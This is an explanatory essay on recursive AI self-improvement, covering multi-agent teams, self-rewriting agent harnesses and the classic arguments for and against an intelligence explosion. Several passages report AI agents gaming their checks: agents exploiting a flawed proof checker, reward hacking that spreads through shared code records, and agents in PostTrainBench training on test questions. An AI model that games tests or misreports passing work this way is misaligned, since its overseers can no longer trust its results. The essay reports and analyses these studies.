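In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and then combined their outputs. In the others, they reported to a central coordinator, exchanged messages as equals, or did both. The researchers tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that included web browsing, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total compute.

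The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. Agents exchanging messages as equals gained 9.2% in web browsing. In the planning game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has learned about a task in one place, whereas a team has to compress it into messages and use part of its budget to write and read them.

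Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times by the researchers' measure, because nothing caught an agent's mistake before it reached the final result. A central coordinator that checked the work reduced this to 4.4 times.

These results only partly apply to a company with millions of copies. Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed, so each member of a team had less to work with than the single agent did. They tested whether dividing a compute budget helps, whereas a company that starts more copies adds to the budget. Their statistical model also accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. AI research includes both kinds of work. Testing a hundred unrelated ideas should suit a team, while a series of experiments in which each result determines what to try next is more like the planning game.

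### Errors spread along with skills

The shared records that let agents build on one another's work can also spread bad work. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the trick of exploiting it spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. According to the technology site tbreak, the fake proofs spread through the agents' shared library, and some agents audited the fakes or refused to continue.

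*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread, with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid used programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests. An agent could obey by submitting correct code or by stopping to report the problem. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule.

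Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked whatever passed the visible tests as accepted. Among those whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. In a later experiment with three OpenAI models, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and measured the share of agents that cheated:

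| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's high cheating rate when the record contains no cheats is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, adding only that sentence raised the number of single agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

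Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid's two explanations are that an "accepted" label may act as permission and that the record shows agents a method that works. The second is troubling for anyone hoping to speed up research through sharing, because agents learn useful techniques from a teammate's code in the same way.

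Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The models' weights never changed, so whatever an agent had picked up was in its context. Vaid leaves open whether training new models on such records would make the cheating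 permanent.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat. Copies of one model can therefore share a resistance to cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. But Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

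Better checking would help. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and found that copying fell from 96% to 68% in response to one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Programming problems have tests that can be hidden, but the only convincing test of a new idea about how to train AI models may be a long and expensive experiment. Until somebody runs it, thousands of agents could be building on a mistake.

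### One mind or many?

So far, the limits on teamwork have been described as losses from an ideal in which a million copies do a million times the work. In their *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) instead see organised groups as the source of intelligence itself. They reject the idea of a single enormous mind that improves itself until it is godlike. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new kinds of social organisation, without any improvement in individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do what none of their members could do alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy they helped to run.

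Their evidence from AI is a study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The written reasoning often resembles a debate among different perspectives that question and check one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles like those of a judge or jury, as into the agents themselves. They expect people to remain part of these institutions.

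The study supports a narrower conclusion than the article draws. It suggests that debate improves reasoning, but the debate takes place inside a single model, without messages or a second copy. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that one agent can beat a team when each step depends on the last. The historical examples are analogies, and human groups may have needed institutions partly because people cannot copy skills from one brain to another.

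Good and Kurzweil both imagined many machines acting as one, which is not quite the same as a single mind. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible routes to superintelligence: larger versions of existing systems, new approaches to AI, recursive improvement, and large collectives of agents. These routes can combine. If organisation limits what a group of agents can do, one agent can improve the whole system by designing a better way for the others to divide and check their work, without changing any model's weights.

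## What can a machine change when it redesigns itself?

Source code is well suited to Kurzweil's third step, in which machines redesign themselves, because a programmer can read it. An engineer who wants a cooler room can read a line such as "if the room is warmer than 25 degrees, switch on the fan", change 25 to 22, and predict the result.

A model's weights are much harder to edit in this way. A machine can read all of them within minutes, but it can't tell from reading them what a change would do. If one weight out of a trillion is 0.017, nothing in the file shows whether changing it to 0.019 would make the model better at designing chips or worse at French. Researchers can calculate small changes to some of a model's weights that alter a single fact it has learned, but nobody knows how to find the weights that make a model a good engineer and improve them by inspection. Training doesn't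 require an understanding of what each weight does, only a measure of error and a great deal of compute. To improve its own weights, a machine therefore has to train them, as its human developers did.

### Five things to change, at very different speeds

The weights are only part of an AI system. The program around the model, which developers call the *harness* or scaffold, contains the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, its stored notes and the code that controls what happens next. The harness is ordinary source code, so Kurzweil's description fits it well. The model also depends on the training method, the chips and the factories that make the chips.

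| What changes | Example | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A better tool for editing files | Seconds to write, often hours to test |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | New practice problems with checked answers | Hours to weeks |
| Training method and architecture | A more efficient way to train the next model | Months |
| Chip design | A smaller circuit for multiplying numbers | Years |
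| Chip factories | A successor to today's chip-printing machines | Decades |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives three of these times in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: seconds to redesign a scaffold, months to improve the main stage of training, and decades to replace extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips. Chan and colleagues say that hardware cycles take years and that one training run can take three months or more. The time for fine-tuning is a rougher estimate because it depends on the model's size and the amount of new training.

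Ord doubts that the fastest loops can do much alone. Each covers only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at AI research, so he expects its gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. How long each round takes also determines what kind of growth is possible.

### Editing oneself or building a successor

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI system that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system, but the two are quite different in practice. Self-editing keeps most of what already works, but a bad edit can damage the ability needed to fix the mistake. A new model requires a full training run. The old model only writes code, prepares data and runs experiments, so it doesn't need to understand its own weights or even have access to them.

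Kurzweil's wording suggests a machine that edits itself, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine designs better machines. Good's version requires less, because if today's models can help train better ones, the cycle of improvement can proceed even though no model can read its own weights.

### A machine that waits for proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-editing machine that could never make a change for the worse, provided its assumptions were true. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas that refer to themselves inspired the design. The machine runs two programs side by side. One works on its task, such as steering a robot, and the other looks for proofs. It also stores a set of axioms, or statements to take as given. They describe the hardware, the cost of each action, whatever is known about the surroundings and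 the machine's own starting program. They also define its goal, which is typically to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the machine's last step, and E means the expected value. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software and tries to prove for each one that

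*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program).

As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. Keeping the present program would mean continuing to search, so the proof also shows that this rewrite is worth more than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. It also cannot swap its goal for an easier one unless it first proves that the swap serves its current goal.

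Some rewrites should be easy to justify, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either side of the inequality exactly.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even with unlimited compute the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites. A real machine would also miss every rewrite whose proof was too long for it to find. Schmidhuber's 2006 revision ends with the open practical question of which theorems a builder should supply at the start, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

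For systems built on language models, the obstacle is more basic. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a tool for running tests may not help an agent that writes software. The effect depends on how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another. To prove the benefit, the machine would have to deduce how a model with billions of weights will respond to tasks it has not yet seen. Better theorem-proving software would not be enough, because somebody would first have to write true axioms about those tasks.

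Engineers routinely improve AI systems without proving beforehand that a change will help. They try the change, measure the result and keep it if it works. This seems to count against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either.

### Generate a variant, test it, keep it

The Darwin Gödel Machine automates that routine. Zhang and colleagues began with one simple coding agent, a fixed model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then went as follows:

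1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

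After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the new features were simple, such as viewing and replacing part of a file instead of the whole, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

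The improvements also carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The improvements carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

The result most relevant to the intelligence-explosion argument comes from a control run in which the original agent made all the changes. The run's early gains were good but soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better than the original at improving agents, as well as at fixing software. In another control run, the system kept only its latest working version, and one bad edit could hold back everything that followed. The archive avoided this. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds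 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only immediate gains would have abandoned that line.

The agents could not change the model's weights, the tests, the rules for keeping the archive or the method of choosing parents. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, with two rounds running at once, so each round lasted about eight hours. That is far longer than Ord's "seconds", presumably in large part because every child had to be tested on real programming tasks.

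### Can the improver improve itself?

Later systems have varied the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the fixed parts was the step that turns test records into an instruction for the next change, which people had written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system change that step too. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and it can rewrite both.

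On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the earlier system made with its hand-written step. They also improved outside coding, from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot, and from 0 to 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. The zero is misleading, because the original agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

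Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improving part had itself become better. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task unfamiliar to them. In 50 rounds, the original improver and improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine typically achieved nothing. The evolved hyperagents produced much better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improving part. Their changes to themselves included a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

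This is some of the most direct evidence that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the improvement started from a very low base, since the original grading agent also failed on format. The models, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Does a fixed model run out of gains?

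All of these systems rewrite the program around a model but never change the model's weights. A critic can reasonably object that a better program only brings out ability the model already has, and that the gains must soon end.

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a single fixed model play text-based games, rewrite its own harness and rewrite the procedure for rewriting it. The model's score rose by 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI and by 33.0 on Crafter, but it made no progress on the much harder NetHack. Zhou concludes that a redesigned harness cannot overcome the limits of the model inside it. The model could reason at length while rewriting but not while playing, so some of the gain may come from reasoning done in advance and saved as code.

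Scores can also rise without a better design. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided each gain into extra compute, overfitting and a remainder. They measured the effect of extra compute by giving the original harness as much compute as the evolved one used. They measured overfitting, meaning tricks that work only on a particular benchmark, by disabling the tricks they could find and recording how far the score fell. The remainder was the most that could be real improvement. For example, one small model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench. Overfitting and extra compute each explained 23% of that, leaving at most about 15 points of real improvement.

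Across the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%, so no more than about a third was general improvement. In one case, a harness for a simulation of household tasks grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a perfect score. It used a table of where objects are usually found and a set of fixed rules, and never called the model.

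Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, came closest to self-improvement when it rewrote its own harness. It gained nothing on SWE-bench. It gained 48.6 points on a set of mathematics problems, all from overfitting, and 6.9 points on a creativity test, three quarters of which were explained by extra compute. Opus made clearer real gains on SWE-bench when it rewrote harnesses for weaker models, although two of those four harnesses did worse than the original on tasks held back from the search.

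Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether rewriting the harness was worth the compute it used. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three models averaged 68.2% with the starting harness and 67.4% after five rounds of rewriting without access to the tests. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3%. When the tests were available to guide the search, the models averaged 67.6% at the start, 69.7% after rewriting and 82.0% with repeated attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, far more than the five tested here, so gains may still appear over longer runs.

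On long games with unfamiliar rules, however, the system beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by adapting the harness to each game. Its margin was 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement, require adaptation and give detailed feedback during play. AI research shares the first two features, but its feedback is often slow.

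The theoretical paper *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) accepts that fixed weights probably put a ceiling on a system's progress, but argues that progress towards it need not be smooth. Gains level off predictably while the set of programs the system can reach stays the same, but progress can jump when a single change makes new kinds of program reachable. For instance, an agent that builds itself a simulator might then test ideas it could not have tested before.

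The objection is therefore right that there is a limit, though not always about how soon a system reaches it. Harness changes alone are unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion. To produce one, they would have to make AI systems better at the slower work of training new models and designing new chips.

### AI systems at work on the slower layers

AI has contributed to AI development for years. Ord's examples of partial automation include a 2016 method for finding better training algorithms and a 2022 discovery of more efficient ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in most of a model's calculations.

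Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, extended this to Google's own operations. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses, but only slightly. It made an important operation in the training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%, or less than a day in a three-month run. These figures imply that the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

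AI has also helped to design the chips. In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has since used the method for several generations of its AI chips, although other researchers dispute that it beats existing design software. A company that saves months on layout still has to check the design, manufacture the chips and install them.

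The training method is easier to change, at least on a small scale. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent to improve the training code of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. With those changes, a larger model reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02, a saving of 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent found improvements an expert had missed. The changes carried over from the small model to the larger one, but both were tiny by the standards of leading companies, where each test costs far more.

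Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through *post-training*, the stages that follow its initial training on large amounts of text. PostTrainBench, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues released in 2026, tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent gets a small model that has had only its initial training, and has ten hours on one powerful chip to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent has to find or create the data, choose a method and run the training.

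In the March 2026 results, models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The developers had far more time and compute, but they were training for general use, while each agent could concentrate on one test. This focus sometimes helped an agent beat the developers. On a test of using software tools, one agent brought a Google model to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained. The agents were working on models much smaller than the ones that powered them, so even in the best results, one AI system was improving another, not itself.

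## Does a smarter designer always build a smarter successor?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left out the premises his argument needs to go beyond one round of improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied them in *The Singularity* (2010), so anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they think is false.

### Chalmers's chain of designers

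Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

He uses "soon" to mean within decades. He adds to each premise the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

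Whether the second premise holds depends on how people make the first human-level machine. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has the same drawback, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, because engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and developers have extended the method many times, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

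The third premise contains Good's cycle. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and suppose that AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀. If AI₁ is also δ times as good at designing intelligence, it can build an AI₂ that is δ times as intelligent as itself. After *n* rounds,

intelligence of AIₙ = δⁿ × intelligence of AI₀.

With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% per round, the chain passes 100 times its starting level after 49 rounds.

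The argument rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a gain of 10% might lead to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series builds a smarter successor, yet intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. So even if every machine builds a smarter successor, there is no explosion unless the gains stay large enough.

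Chalmers notes that the thesis could hold for only one type of system, and for only a hundred rounds or so, and still lead to AI++. He also offers a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. This version requires an ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as science. If programming ability rose sharply but had little connection with science, the result would be a lot of excellent software but few scientific discoveries.

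Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds: structural obstacles, such as shrinking gains or an upper limit on intelligence; weak links between abilities; and defeaters, such as people or machines choosing to stop the process. He considers shrinking gains the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks a deliberate stop is more likely. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had halted near the upper limit of intelligence.

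His direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability, not general intelligence. Experiments with agents that rewrite their own programs provide somewhat better evidence, but they cannot show whether the gains would last for dozens of generations.

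### What human evolution suggests

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, framed the problem with a number from nuclear physics called *k*. It is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number would be for a machine that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Would it get back less than it put in, slightly more or much more? He looked for evidence in the history of the human brain.

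Natural selection is useful evidence because it produced better brains without becoming a smarter designer. It relied on mutation and selection throughout human evolution, so if better brains had become steeply harder to find, progress should have slowed. On the dates Yudkowsky uses, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He thinks tools, campfires and brain size also suggest a steady or slightly accelerating advance.

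Yudkowsky also argues from the size and energy use of the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Evolution would not have favoured an organ that needs so much energy unless the extra tissue improved survival and reproduction enough to make up for it. He concludes that as the brain's internal methods improved, adding brain tissue became more worthwhile. He then considers a designer that, unlike evolution, benefits from its own work. If mutation and selection could make steady progress, a designer that becomes more capable with each step should progress faster and faster.

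Yudkowsky considers the possibility that selection for intelligence grew stronger over time. In that case evolution may have been putting in more and more effort for the same gains, which would hide diminishing returns. He answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about

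2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations

to do so. With an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen very low, most improvements would have disappeared and brains would have almost stopped evolving. Yudkowsky allows one exception. A small gain in intelligence could have brought a disproportionate reward, for example if everybody wanted the cleverest available mate, and a machine working on a scientific problem would get no such bonus.

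The argument makes it less likely that the difficulty of building minds rises steeply at every level. It is weaker evidence about the proportionality thesis, because it relies on how many offspring better brains brought, not on how well their owners could design minds. Language also complicates the evidence, because once people could accumulate knowledge, a modest change in the brain may have enormously increased what they achieved, and that could happen only once. The fossil record also stops at the human level. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty to jump exactly there, and points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

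By the same reasoning, he predicted that a self-improving system would either stall or break through into very fast growth, with only a narrow range in between. AI systems have spent years making modest contributions to AI development, such as AlphaEvolve's slight speed-up of Gemini's training. This doesn't refute his prediction, because he was writing about systems that improve without outside help, and people still direct most of this work. But it does show that a system can speed up parts of the development cycle before it can run the whole cycle itself.

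### One machine or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, expects machines to speed up growth without any one of them getting far ahead of the others. He thinks progress comes from many small tools and discoveries spread across an economy, and that an AI developer relies on nearly all of them. As Yudkowsky summarises the position, no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-level machines wouldn't change that. Hanson still expects rapid change. In 1998 he predicted that the time the world economy takes to double would fall to between a month and a year.

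Yudkowsky answers that the economy is less formidable than its size suggests. Most people are not scientists, most scientists are not working on the relevant problem, and those who are spend much of their time learning what others already know. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as civilisation effectively applies to such a problem. This guess covers only thinking, but a project also needs chips, electricity and specialised equipment, which a machine cannot produce just by thinking more efficiently than a group of people.

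Later developments give both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. A single general model now does work that once required many separate programs, which counts against the idea that ability must come from a large collection of specialised tools. But such models often improve the way Hanson would expect. Karpathy's agent, for example, sped up training by combining many small changes. The two men disagree mostly about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. They are closer than their heated debate suggests on whether machines would make progress much faster.

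### Chollet: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, rejected the whole idea in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded under another name.)

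Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, an octopus is good at living as an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not an average over every possible problem, because it contains patterns. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

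(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, this rule gives a probability of 5/6 for heads and 1/6 for tails. It can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a fixed guess of 73% heads works only for a coin with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated, while the rule would keep predicting about 50% for each. None of these methods would have an advantage if all sequences were equally likely. The intelligence-explosion argument depends only on some minds being able to handle many more situations than others, which is the case in a universe with patterns.

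Chollet also argued that a mind needs a culture. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire normal language, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had little to work with. He inferred that making an artificial brain more powerful would achieve little unless its surroundings developed too. Yudkowsky agreed that every learner needs some experience, but denied that this establishes how much it needs or how long that must take. His example was Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass the knowledge of the board game Go that people had built up over centuries. It learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

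AI progress since 2017 has partly contradicted Chollet and partly supported him. He described the AI of the time as specialised in "extremely narrow tasks", but today one model can write software, analyse a company's accounts and discuss medieval law. Such models acquired their breadth from an enormous quantity of human writing, though, much as Chollet's account of culture would suggest. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because the rules of Go determine who has won. Ord notes that much recent progress has likewise come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Machines can therefore take in human culture much faster than a child can, and go beyond it in some fields, but it remains unclear whether they can go beyond it in fields without a clear test of success.

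Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole creates AI, and that a single machine, like a single person, could not build its own superior. Yudkowsky pointed to a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated through an online forum with help from four chess masters. The game shows that one good mind can defeat many minds working together. But chess unusually favours a single mind, because the moves come one after another and there is little work to divide. It is much harder for one mind to master the thousands of different skills needed to make an advanced chip, although many copies of one model may be able to do so.

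Finally, Chollet observed that self-improvement is nothing new. Better robots help to make better robots, and science produces instruments that improve science. Yet he thought scientific progress had been steady, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He concluded that bottlenecks and opposing forces prevent such systems from growing exponentially in practice. This is false as a general rule, because the world economy has grown exponentially for long periods. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about recent science, however, and blamed bureaucracy. That explanation is convenient for his argument, because he assumes a unified machine would not have this problem.

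Chollet's comparison with science also overlooks that scientists have benefited from better tools, but nobody has been able to make their brains larger or faster. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, without faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up 50 times. Giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would, he guessed, speed it up at most five times. Most of the disagreement depends on these intuitions, since Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, while Yudkowsky thinks they are the main one. Chollet is still right that a feedback loop can exist for centuries without exploding, so an argument for an explosion has to show how strong and how fast the loop is.

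### Does the study of minds get harder as it advances?

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that writing software with human-level intelligence would first require a scientific understanding of how the mind works. They thought this understanding becomes harder to extend as it grows, because each advance uncovers more detail and requires more specialised theories, an effect they called the *complexity brake*. In their view, faster computers would not help much because researchers lacked insight.

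Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed. The genome contains the brain's design, and after compression it takes up only about 50 million bytes, less than many ordinary programs. Fifty million bytes is too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections, so most of its structure must come from repeating a limited set of patterns and from learning. A researcher who understood the patterns would not need a separate theory for each connection.

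That answer limits how much information the design contains, but not how hard the design is to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. The genome also needs a living cell and a developing body to produce a brain, and researchers would have to understand their chemistry too.

Later progress in AI made both positions outdated. Engineers built today's AI without first explaining the human mind, and they improve it without fully understanding how it works. The complexity brake slows understanding, but engineers can build capable systems before they understand them. The objection survives in a more general form, that each further improvement in AI may take more effort than the last, whether it comes from theory or from trial and error.

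### Are the growth assumptions too strong?

Thorstad concedes more than Chollet does. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate, by several orders of magnitude. To show the risk of extending a trend, he cites a 1960 model in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026. The model matched population growth at the time, but birth rates later fell, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

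Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up an entire process, and physical resources run out. Researchers have partly measured the size of these three difficulties. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He applies these doubts to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a simple equation:

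rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom imagined a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with past progress in computing. Recalcitrance would then fall as the system improved, and once the system supplied the effort itself, its growth would accelerate towards infinity. Thorstad answers that the effort behind past progress was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, chip companies had to increase their research effort about eighteenfold to keep up the same pace. The number of transistors on a chip also doesn't measure intelligence. It rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

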